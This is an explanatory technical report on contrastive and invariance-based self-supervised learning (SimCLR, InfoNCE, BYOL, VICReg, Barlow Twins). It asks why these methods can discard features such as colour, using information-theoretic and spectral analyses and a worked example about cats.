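# Discriminative and generic features in contrastive and invariance-based learning, and their effect on transfer

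## Encoders, training losses and tests of transfer

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to give similar codes to two inputs that count as the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, while keeping the codes of other inputs apart. Invariance-based learning is the wider family of methods that pull the codes of matching inputs together, some of which need no non-matching inputs. Researchers use these methods mostly for pretraining, before they have chosen a task for the network. They judge the result largely by transfer, meaning its usefulness on tasks that played no part in pretraining. A network can match pairs very well and still transfer badly to a task that depends on something the matching pairs did not share.

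In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a network trains on photographs with randomly shifted colours and learns to give a cat the same code whether it appears ginger, green or grey. If the training succeeded completely, a ginger cat and a grey cat of the same build and pose would have the same code, so the network could not later be used to sort cats by coat colour. How much colour information real networks discard, and at which layer, is an empirical question.

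### The parts of the network

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, which has the usual parts of a contrastive method. It uses three augmentations, or random alterations of an input: cropping and resizing, colour distortion, and blurring. Two altered copies ("views") of the same image form a positive pair. The encoder, also called the backbone, turns each view into a representation, which is a list of 2048 numbers in the default setting. A small network called the projection head then maps that list to 128 numbers. The pretraining loss, which training minimises, depends on the encoder only through those 128 numbers. After pretraining, SimCLR discards the head and keeps the encoder.

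The encoder and head are layers of one network, trained together and distinguished by their purpose. In *Contrastive Representation Learning*, Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020) give the encoder the job of describing the input in general and the head the job of measuring how similar two inputs are. They argue that if the same layer does both, the push for similarity forces it to discard potentially useful information. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) go further and explicitly use their head to eliminate whatever distinguishes the two views.

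SimCLR needs colour distortion to learn about objects, even though the distortion may remove colour information needed for the coat-colour task. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph tend to have nearly the same mix of colours, so without it a network can match crops by their colour histograms and learn little about objects. Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth to the full setting increased SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1000 classes, from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on class labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

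### InfoNCE and a batch of two cats

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. It treats matching as a multiple-choice question: given one view, pick its true partner out of a set of candidates. The wrong candidates are the negatives, and in SimCLR they are simply the views of the other images in the batch. For a view with code $z_i$ and partner $z_i^{+}$, SimCLR's version is

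$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The sum is over the partner and all the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a batch has two photographs, one of a ginger cat and one of a grey cat, with two views of each. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the head outputs only two numbers per view: $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (0.8, 0.6)$ for the ginger cat, $b = (0, 1)$ and $b' = (-0.6, 0.8)$ for the grey one. The view $a'$ has similarity 0.8 to its partner $a$, 0.6 to $b$ and 0 to $b'$. Dividing these by $\tau = 0.5$ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 3.32 and 1. The partner's share of the total is 4.95/9.27, or 0.53, so the loss for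 $a'$ is −ln 0.53, about 0.63. The results for all four views are as follows.

| View | Similarity to its partner | Similarity to the negatives | Partner's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.8 | 0 and −0.6 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| $a'$ | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| $b$ | 0.8 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| $b'$ | 0.8 | −0.6 and 0 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The batch loss is the average, 0.43. Most of it comes from $a'$ and $b$, which belong to different cats but lie close together, so training will mainly push those two apart. A lower temperature strengthens this effect: at $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is 0.13 for $a'$ and 0.0003 for $a$, so training acts almost entirely on the confusable pair. Because of the negatives, the loss would be high if the network gave every view the same code. Each partner would then get a share of one third, and the loss would be ln 3, about 1.10.

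A feature lowers this loss if partners share it and other images lack it. Build, pose, background and unaltered colour can all meet this condition. But if each view is given its own random tint, the tint of $a$ does not predict the tint of $a'$.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that log N minus the loss, for N candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two inputs (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). This bound can never exceed log N, however much information the inputs share, so a low loss is not a reliable measurement of that information, although people have been tempted to read it as one. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimates it accurately but did not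 improve results on downstream tasks, the tasks for which people later use the encoder.

### Training without negatives

Several methods drop the negatives and must avoid the constant code in some other way. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues introduce BYOL, which trains an "online" network to predict a "target" network's output for the other view. Only the online side has a predictor, a small extra network. The target's weights are a slow moving average of the online weights, and the loss does not adjust them directly. A constant code can still solve this prediction problem perfectly, because a constant encoder with a predictor that copies its input brings the error to zero (*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, 2025). Grill and colleagues never saw their training collapse to a constant code. They hypothesize that constant solutions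 are unstable while the predictor stays close to its optimum, because discarding information on the online side cannot then make the target easier to predict. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a moving-average target gives no extra guarantee against collapse once the loss contains an explicit safeguard.

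VICReg and Barlow Twins have such a safeguard. VICReg's loss pulls the two views together, penalises any component of the code whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1, and penalises correlation between components. A constant code has a standard deviation of zero in every component, so it incurs close to the full variance penalty. In *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, Dizayee (2026) removed the variance term, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from about 89.5% to about 19%, where guessing gives 10%. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) computes the correlation of every component in one view with every component in the other, and trains the encoder to push that table towards ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A component that never varies correlates with nothing, so its diagonal entry cannot reach one.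 Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with the diagonal part alone, and 0.1% with the off-diagonal part alone. These safeguards ensure that codes vary from image to image, but not that they vary with coat colour.

### Tests of transfer

All the accuracies so far, except that of the network trained on labels, come from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the representations of a frozen encoder. The new task's labels determine only how the classifier weights and adds up the components of each representation. A nearest-neighbour test involves no further training and gives each test image the most common label among the few labelled images whose representations are closest to its own. In a few-shot test, the classifier gets only a handful of labelled examples per class, usually from classes that are new to the encoder. *A Broad Study on the Transferability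 of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) uses a few-shot test alongside ordinary classification and object detection.

Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the downstream task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR both on full datasets and on only 1% of the ImageNet labels, roughly 13 images per class. Scores from different tests are not interchangeable. For example, Chen and colleagues' widest encoder classified car models with 60.0% accuracy under a linear probe and 92.1% after fine-tuning.

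### Discriminative and generic features

A discriminative feature is one that lowers the pretraining loss by separating inputs that the loss treats as different. These are images of different classes when training uses class labels, and views of different images when it uses InfoNCE. A generic feature is one that is useful for many downstream tasks, whether or not it lowers the pretraining loss. Usefulness depends on the range of tasks considered, so a feature that helps with every task in animal photography may be worthless for X-rays.

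Pretraining works because the two categories overlap heavily. The outline of a cat helps to match two crops of one photograph and also helps to recognise breeds, so it is both discriminative and generic. Coat colour is useful for many tasks, but it is discriminative only if the augmentations do not change colour. Labels, like augmentations, can exclude features from what the network learns. *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* (2020) concludes that training on class labels makes the network represent all members of a class similarly, which steers it towards discriminative patterns and away from patterns that are uninformative for the classification. This report uses "loss of generality" for the resulting drop in usefulness on other tasks.

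### Three claims about the missing information

"The network has lost the colour" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An encoder can discard information about a feature entirely. If it discards coat colour, two cats that differ only in colour get the same code, and no classifier working from that code can separate them. *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off* (2022) describes something close to this in networks trained on class labels. It argues that prolonged training compresses the input until too little information about downstream tasks remains, and calls this over-compression.

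A weaker claim is that the information is present but hard to extract with a linear classifier. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, a linear probe on the frozen codes was 64.6% accurate at identifying which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. A classifier with a single hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same codes, close to the 74.6% of a network trained end to end on the sound labels. A linear probe alone would therefore have greatly understated how much information about the sounds the codes contained.

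The information may instead be missing only from the last layers, while earlier layers still hold it. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet labels with different losses. Many of the losses that improved ImageNet accuracy produced frozen features that transferred substantially worse. But the networks' features differed only in the last few layers, and the choice of loss made little difference after full fine-tuning.

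All three can be true of one network at different depths. Colour might be absent from the output of the head, tangled up with other features at the output of the encoder, and easy to read a few layers earlier. Each layer of a plain feed-forward network computes its output from the layer before, so a later layer cannot restore information that an earlier one has erased. It can, however, make information easier to read by untangling features that an earlier layer left mixed. If the information is tangled, the remedy is a more flexible classifier. If it is missing only from the last layers, the remedy is to read from an earlier layer. If it is missing throughout, the network needs further training or different pretraining.

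### From specific layers to discarded heads

The idea that the last layers are the specialised ones is older than contrastive pretraining in its present form. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, started from the observation that the first layer of almost any image network learns the same edge and colour detectors, whatever the task, while the last layer must be specific to its classes. To find where the change happens, they split the 1000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes.

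The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly worse, and layers four to seven clearly worse. Specialisation explained only part of this drop. As a control, the researchers copied layers into a new network trained on the *same* half of the classes, where specialisation can do no harm, and accuracy still fell when they split the network at its middle layers. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that newly trained upper layers could not relearn. The loss of this co-adaptation explained most of the drop at layers three to five, and specialisation dominated only at layers six and seven. When the copied layers were allowed to keep learning, the drop disappeared, and the networks beat those trained directly on the target classes by 1.6% on average.

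Le-Khac and colleagues recount that early contrastive researchers would train a standard encoder, compare its layers on downstream tasks, and usually find that a hidden layer did best. In 2020 Chen and colleagues deliberately added a nonlinear head, and found that the layer before it beat the layer after it by more than 10 percentage points under a linear probe. They conjectured that the contrastive loss makes the head remove information, such as the colour and orientation of objects. In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues measured gaps of up to about 30 points on ImageNet. They connected this to the 2014 result, since discarding the head removes the layers most specialised to the training task.

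## Information that a minimal representation leaves out

Contrastive training rewards an encoder only for information that two views share, so a well-trained encoder should keep that information and discard the rest. This is the usual explanation of why a representation might omit colour, and information theory makes it precise enough to test.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, has a short formula:

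$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The entropy $H(X)$ measures uncertainty about $X$ in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$. Processing cannot add information, so a code contains no more information about anything else than the image it came from. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that re-encoding a quantity in a smooth and invertible way leaves its mutual information with everything else unchanged. Mutual information therefore does not measure how easily a classifier can read a code.

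Suppose that every cat has a shape (slim or stocky), a coat texture (smooth or curly) and a colour (ginger or grey), each decided by an independent coin toss. Two views of a cat show the same shape and texture, but the augmentation gives each view its own random colour. Each view then contains three bits of information, two of which it shares with the other view.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines an encoder as sufficient if its code $z_1$ of the first view $v_1$ keeps all the information that $v_1$ contains about the second view $v_2$, so that $I(z_1;v_2) = I(v_1;v_2)$. A sufficient encoder is minimal if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about $v_1$, measured by $I(z_1;v_1)$.

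| What the code of the first view stores | Bits about the first view | Bits about the second view | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | Not sufficient |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | Not sufficient |
| Shape and texture | 2 | 2 | Minimal sufficient |
| Shape, texture and colour | 3 | 2 | Sufficient, not minimal |

The minimal sufficient representation holds two bits, and none of them concern the colour in the first view.

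### Why a minimal representation can fail a task

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general argument in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. The aim of contrastive training is to maximise the mutual information between the two views' codes, which cannot exceed the information that the views share. With enough capacity and data, an encoder can reach that limit, and its codes are then sufficient. Wang and colleagues add that the codes will also be approximately minimal, because all the supervision for each view comes from the other.

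Now let $T$ be whatever a downstream task asks about, with the first view as the input. The quantity $I(v_1;T \mid v_2)$ is the task information that the first view has and the second lacks. Wang and colleagues prove that

$$I(v_1;T) = I(z_1^{\min};T) + I(v_1;T \mid v_2)$$

$$I(z_1^{\mathrm{suf}};T) = I(z_1^{\min};T) + I(z_1^{\mathrm{suf}};T \mid v_2)$$

where $z_1^{\min}$ is the minimal sufficient representation and $z_1^{\mathrm{suf}}$ is any sufficient one. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so no sufficient representation has less task information than the minimal one. The proof splits the information about $T$ into a part that involves the second view and a part that does not. Sufficient representations all agree on the part that involves the second view. They differ in how much they keep of the remainder, and the minimal one keeps none.

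If the task is to name the colour in the first view, the minimal code omits the whole bit needed, so a classifier using it can only guess. If the task is to pick out cats that are both ginger and curly, the answer has 0.81 bits of entropy. The minimal code supplies 0.31 bits by ruling out smooth cats, and the other half bit is lost. For numerical predictions, Wang and colleagues show that under standard assumptions about the shape of the errors, each lost bit multiplies the smallest achievable squared error by four.

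These equations assume that the minimal code contains nothing the second view lacks. This is true in the example because the views share each attribute completely or not at all, but real colour distortion often shifts colours only within a range, so one view's colour gives some information about the other's. Suppose the two views show the same colour three times out of four. The first view's colour then carries 0.19 bits about the second view. A sufficient code must preserve this information, which requires storing the colour in full, since ginger and grey now lead to different predictions. The formula would give a loss of 0.81 bits, but the minimal sufficient code loses nothing. In practice, training may still produce a code that omits colour, because storing it improves the training objective by at most 0.19 bits, compared with a full bit each for shape and texture.

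Whether the omitted information matters depends on the task. *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that either view alone is approximately sufficient for the downstream task, which makes unshared information mostly irrelevant to it. Wang and colleagues call this assumption overly idealistic. In their example, a video and its soundtrack share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object. Some researchers still want minimality for robustness. *MEASURE* (2025), for example, seeks it for classifying sleep stages from recordings that differ from the training data. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that even a minimal sufficient representation may keep too much, because two views can also share information that is irrelevant to the task.

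### Keeping more of the input

Since the task is still unknown during pretraining, Wang and colleagues reward the code for containing more information of any kind about its own input:

$$\max \; I(z_1;z_2) + \lambda_1 I(z_1;v_1) + \lambda_2 I(z_2;v_2)$$

Two additions to SimCLR are meant to make the code keep more information about the view. One trains a decoder to reconstruct the view from its code. The other adds random noise to the code and pushes the codes of different inputs apart. The table gives linear-probe accuracies for SimCLR with and without these additions.

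| Pretraining data | Test data | SimCLR | With reconstruction | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76% | 85.78% | 85.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 29.52% | 33.67% | 34.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.81% | 54.16% | 54.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 92.41% | 95.84% | 94.96% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01% | 61.60% | 61.37% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.86% | 63.56% | 61.99% |
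| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.52% | 94.53% | 94.34% |

The additions made little difference on the pretraining dataset but helped on others, as the theory predicts. The gains were much larger for the small encoders trained on CIFAR-10 than for those trained on ImageNet. Reconstruction also raised average precision in object detection on the Pascal VOC photographs from 45.5 to 48.1. When Wang and colleagues increased SimCLR's training on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 600 passes through the data, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose while its average accuracy on the other datasets fell. Setting $\lambda$ too high also reduced accuracy, which they attribute to noise entering the code along with useful information.

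These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. A linear probe can do poorly either because the representation lacks the information or because the information is in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Wang and colleagues say that their theory assumes the information is in its most suitable form. The evidence from the spreading term is especially ambiguous, because SimCLR's negatives already push codes apart, and pushing them further could help by rearranging the codes rather than by retaining more information.

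Their more direct test of minimality is also weak. They added two penalties that other researchers had designed to remove unshared information, and every accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that SimCLR's codes were already close to minimal. But in their set-up both penalties amount to the squared distance between the codes of the two views, which SimCLR's loss already tends to keep small. They also chose the strength of each penalty by accuracy on the pretraining dataset. The penalties might therefore have had little effect even if the codes held plenty of unshared information.

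### What pushes colour out

Sufficiency alone does not require an encoder to discard colour. An encoder that copies its whole input is also sufficient and reaches the same maximum mutual information as the minimal one, so some other criterion has to favour the minimal encoder over the copy.

One such thing is the similarity score. Write each attribute of the cat as +1 or −1 and scale the code to length one. If the code stores only shape and texture, the two views of a cat always have a cosine similarity of 1. If it also stores colour with equal weight, the similarity is 1 when the random colours agree and 1/3 when they differ, so the average is 2/3. With a large number $N$ of candidates, the average InfoNCE loss is approximately

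$$\ln N + \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{s^-/\tau}\right] - \mathbb{E}[s^+]/\tau$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity to the partner and $s^-$ the similarity to a random negative. At $\tau = 0.5$ this comes to $\ln N - 1.13$ without colour and $\ln N - 0.71$ with it, so the code that drops colour wins.

The penalty comes from the score, not from mutual information. If training could also learn the weight the score gives each attribute, it could set the weight of colour to zero, and the full copy would do as well as the minimal code. A projection head that removes colour has the same effect.

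Limited capacity adds to the pressure. An encoder with room for only two bits would have to give up shape or texture in order to store colour, and its loss would rise. (For wider codes, a spectral analysis of the loss can predict which features fit.)

The effect of the optimiser is harder to isolate. Tschannen and colleagues used the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as the two views. In one experiment their encoders were invertible by design, so every setting of the weights preserved all the information. Training still raised the accuracy of a linear probe above the roughly 85% that a linear classifier achieved on the raw pixels. The researchers also deliberately trained an invertible encoder on which a linear probe did worse than on the pixels. Codes with identical information can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, and the contrastive loss favours some of them for reasons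 unrelated to the amount of information they contain.

Another experiment used an encoder that could lose information but initially copied its input almost perfectly. The same random noise was added to both halves of each image, so the noise was shared information that a sufficient code has to keep. The encoder still became steadily harder to invert during training, apparently because it damped much of the noise. A loss that simply maximised mutual information would not have this effect. The result suggests that training can go past the minimal sufficient representation and weaken even information that the views share.

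### Information in a deterministic network

A more basic objection is that minimality may have no meaning in ordinary networks, which always give the same output for the same input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. For almost any choice of weights, such a network gives different codes to different inputs, even if the codes differ only very slightly. Whatever the network has learned, the mutual information between input and code is therefore infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and equal to the entropy of the dataset if they come from a finite one (12 bits for 4096 equally likely images). None of these encoders holds less information about the input than another, so minimality cannot be used to choose between them.

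Earlier studies reported that the mutual information between a network's input and its activations falls during training, but they rounded the activations into bins before measuring it. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the rounding caused the fall, and that with small enough bins the estimate stayed near the true value, which is constant. Sufficiency is better defined, because neither view determines the other and the information they share can be finite.

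The usual reply is to add randomness. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden layer, which makes the information finite. The mutual information then roughly reflects how many clusters of codes remain distinguishable through the noise. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.05 and 51 at 0.1, so small amounts did little harm. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, object that networks in practice contain no such noise, and put the randomness in the inputs. They treat each training image as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud of similar images. The network is nearly linear within such a cloud, so its outputs are approximately Gaussian too. From this they derive a lower bound on the information between one view's code and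 the other view, and the bound contains the squared distance that VICReg minimises between paired codes. Their tests supported the Gaussian assumption for small clouds but not for large ones.

Both repairs work, but with them "the code has no information about colour" means only that the codes of ginger and grey cats are too close together to tell apart at a chosen noise level. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise concludes that estimates for deterministic networks often describe geometry rather than information. The weaker claim about colour is still useful, because a classifier trained on a limited number of examples will struggle with tiny differences. But the number of bits lost depends on the noise level the researcher picks. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a larger $\lambda$ means more information, instead of measuring it.

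### Which tasks the representation must serve

Tian and colleagues start from the same definitions as Wang and colleagues but recommend that views share less information. They assume the task is known and argue that the best views for it share as little as possible while each keeps everything about the label. A minimal code then contains only what the task requires. If the task depends only on a cat's shape, for example, the views should not share texture. Views that share too little leave the code without some of the label information, and any irrelevant detail they share can hurt generalisation.

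In one test, the views were pairs of patches from the same photograph. As the patches were moved further apart, accuracy on two classification tasks rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. In another test, a network was trained to generate views that shared little information. Without labels, it tended to remove too much information. With some labels to protect the relevant information, accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, reached 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for views made directly from the red, green and blue channels.

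They also built a video version of the three-bit example, in which a handwritten digit moves across a background photograph. One view was a sequence of frames, and the other was an image that shared only one factor with a later frame. The digit and the background each have ten classes, so random guessing gives an error of about 90% for either one.

| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
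|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |

A linear probe could recover almost nothing about most of the factors that the views did not share, which is good evidence for the basic argument. The exception was the encoder whose views shared only position, since a probe could still use its representation to recognise digits far more often than chance. When the views shared all three factors, the digit error was 88.8%, so training can also produce a representation that is far from sufficient.

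Supervised methods tailor features to one relationship between data and labels and to one loss function. In an older analysis, *Le Cam meets LeCun*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) instead look for features that would serve any task on the same data. They define the feature gap as the increase in the lowest achievable loss when decisions must use the features instead of the raw input. Features are generic with quality $\varepsilon$ if, for every task, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible loss. This standard is much stricter than being useful for many tasks. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (2015), by the same researchers, proves that features meet it if and only if some decoder can reconstruct the input from them with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if the features keep only a cat's shape and texture, and its colour is equally likely to be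 either of two, the decoder guesses the colour wrong half the time. Then $\varepsilon$ is one half, and the task of naming the colour has a gap of exactly that size.

For photographs, perfect generic features would have to preserve every pixel, including camera noise that no task needs. The 2015 paper therefore also proves a weaker result, that approximate reconstruction is enough for tasks in which mistaking an input for a close neighbour does little harm. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' reconstruction term, if pixel distance is a sensible measure of closeness for the task.

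Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, define sufficiency relative to a chosen family of future tasks, rather than one task or all tasks. A representation must separate two inputs if their answers differ on at least one task in the family. Adding a task can never reduce the number of distinctions required. A family of tasks about shape and texture needs four codes for the cats, and adding a task about colour raises this to eight. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they added a training objective that preserved the distinctions an expected family would need. This raised their score on compatible new tasks by 0.17 when labelled examples were scarce. With full data the gain was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero.

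A representation must keep the right distinctions in a form that later classifiers can use. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, found that maximising the information between a whole input and its code was often insufficient for learning useful features, and that rewarding information about local regions of the input helped. Meng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an extreme form by applying a different reversible change of coordinates to each sample's code. This destroyed no information, but the score on new tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.015. Undoing the changes restored the score to 0.41.

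## Which features a representation of limited width keeps

Two views of a real photograph share most features only in part, whereas minimal sufficiency sorts information into shared and not shared. An encoder also outputs a fixed number of features, so it may not have room for all the partly shared ones. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) work out in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* that an ideal encoder under these conditions keeps the features that agree most reliably from view to view, whether or not any later task needs them.

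### Ranking features by stability

Take any numerical feature $f$ of a view, such as the amount of orange in it. Someone who has only one view $x$ of a photograph can forecast the value of $f$ in another view of the same photograph. The two-view operator $T$ turns each feature into its best forecast:

$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\right]$$

For certain features, called the eigenfunctions of $T$, the forecast is the feature itself multiplied by a constant, so that $T\psi = \lambda\psi$. The factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the correlation between the feature's values in the two views. An eigenfunction with $\lambda = 1$ never changes between views of one photograph, and one with $\lambda = 0$ is unpredictable from one view to the next. Luthra and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ as a measure of stability. They assume that the eigenfunctions are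 uncorrelated and that any feature is a weighted sum of them.

The training objective in the theory asks for $r$ features whose values agree as closely as possible across views:

$$\max_F \; \mathbb{E}\left[\langle F(X^{(1)}), F(X^{(2)})\rangle\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[F] = 0, \;\; \mathbb{E}[FF^\top] = I_r$$

The constraints require every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and no two features to be correlated. Such features are called whitened. Whitening prevents the constant code, as the variance and correlation terms do in VICReg and Barlow Twins.

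Luthra and colleagues show that the best solution consists of the $r$ most stable eigenfunctions, or a rotation of them. A set of $r$ whitened features distributes $r$ units of weight over the eigenfunctions, with at most one unit on each. A unit on eigenfunction $j$ adds $\lambda_j$ to the objective, so the best solution puts one unit on each of the $r$ most stable eigenfunctions, whatever the downstream labels are. This solution is unique up to rotation as long as the $r$-th most stable eigenfunction is strictly more stable than the next.

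### Three attributes that views sometimes redraw

The cats' three attributes again come from independent coin tosses, now written as +1 (slim, smooth, ginger) or −1 (stocky, curly, grey). Each view independently redraws the shape with probability 0.05, the texture with probability 0.3 and the colour with probability 0.8, by tossing that attribute's coin again. If neither view redraws an attribute, the two views agree on it; otherwise they agree only by chance. An attribute's stability is therefore the probability that neither view redraws it, which is 0.95² = 0.90 for shape, 0.7² = 0.49 for texture and 0.2² = 0.04 for colour.

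Products of attributes are also features. Shape times texture is +1 for slim smooth cats and stocky curly ones, and −1 for the other two combinations. Because views redraw the attributes independently, the stability of this product is 0.90 × 0.49 = 0.44. The three attributes and their four products make seven features, which together with a constant can express any function of the attributes across the eight kinds of cat.

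| Place | Feature | Stability | How often two views agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape | 0.90 | 95.1% |
| 2 | Texture | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| 3 | Shape × texture | 0.44 | 72.1% |
| 4 | Colour | 0.04 | 52.0% |
| 5 | Shape × colour | 0.036 | 51.8% |
| 6 | Texture × colour | 0.020 | 51.0% |
| 7 | Shape × texture × colour | 0.018 | 50.9% |

With two dimensions, the ideal encoder keeps shape and texture. With a third, it adds their product, which raises the objective from 1.39 to 1.83, while colour would raise it only to 1.43. It adds colour when it has a fourth dimension.

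The third dimension is the product of shape and texture, so it adds no information about the cat. It does help a linear classifier, which cannot multiply two features and so could not otherwise separate slim smooth and stocky curly cats from the rest. The three numbers therefore contain only two bits, and the code still omits colour.

The encoder could instead pack colour into a dimension it already uses. For example, a single feature made of four parts shape, two parts texture and one part colour takes a different value for each of the eight kinds of cat, so it preserves all three bits. But its stability is 0.78, compared with 0.90 for shape alone, and a one-dimensional encoder does better on the objective by dropping texture and colour.

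### Captured posterior energy

How well the representation serves a task depends on how much of the task is captured by the features it keeps. Luthra and colleagues consider binary tasks with two equally common labels, $Y = +1$ and $Y = -1$. The posterior score $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average label given the input $x$. It is close to +1 or −1 when the input nearly determines the label, and 0 when the input gives no information about it.

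Captured posterior energy, written $B$, measures how much of this score a weighted sum of the features can reproduce. Formally, it is the average square of the closest such reproduction. It also equals the share of the label's variance that the best linear prediction from the features explains, so it runs from 0 to 1. For whitened features, and for the ideal encoder in particular, it has simple formulas:

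$$B = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[Y F(X)] \right\rVert^2, \qquad B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the correlation between the label and the $j$-th eigenfunction. An invertible linear transformation of the features leaves $B$ unchanged. Unlike mutual information, $B$ can change under an invertible nonlinear transformation, so it measures what a linear probe can extract.

The next table gives $B$ for four tasks about the cats, measured on unaltered photographs. The last task is to decide whether a cat has at least two of the properties slim, smooth and ginger. Its label correlates with strength one half with each of shape, texture, colour and the product of all three, so each contributes a quarter.

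| Task | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slim or stocky? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slim smooth or stocky curly? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ginger or grey? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least two of the three? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

On augmented views, $B$ for the cat's true colour would reach only 0.04 even with four dimensions, because most views show a redrawn colour. Luthra and colleagues measure on unaltered images, so a feature that is barely stable during training can still be fully informative afterwards if the encoder keeps it.

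### Spread within classes and learning from few labels

For whitened features, $B$ also determines how well the two classes separate. Their averages lie at a distance of $\sqrt{B}$ on either side of the origin. The total variance in any direction is 1. Along the line through the two averages, the gap between the classes accounts for $B$ of this variance, and the remaining $1-B$ is variation within the classes. Luthra and colleagues measure the directional spread by adding up the variances of the two classes along that line and dividing by the squared distance between the averages:

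$$\frac{2(1-B)}{4B} = \frac{1-B}{2B}$$

| $B$ | Directional spread | Typical deviation within a class, as a share of the distance between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

At $B = 0.9$ the classes barely overlap along this line, and at $B = 0.1$ they overlap almost completely. Members of a class can still be far apart in other directions. Their spread, summed over all directions, is $(r-B)/(2B)$, which is 49.5 for a 100-dimensional representation even when $B = 1$. A task can therefore become easy without the class collapse that training on labels can produce.

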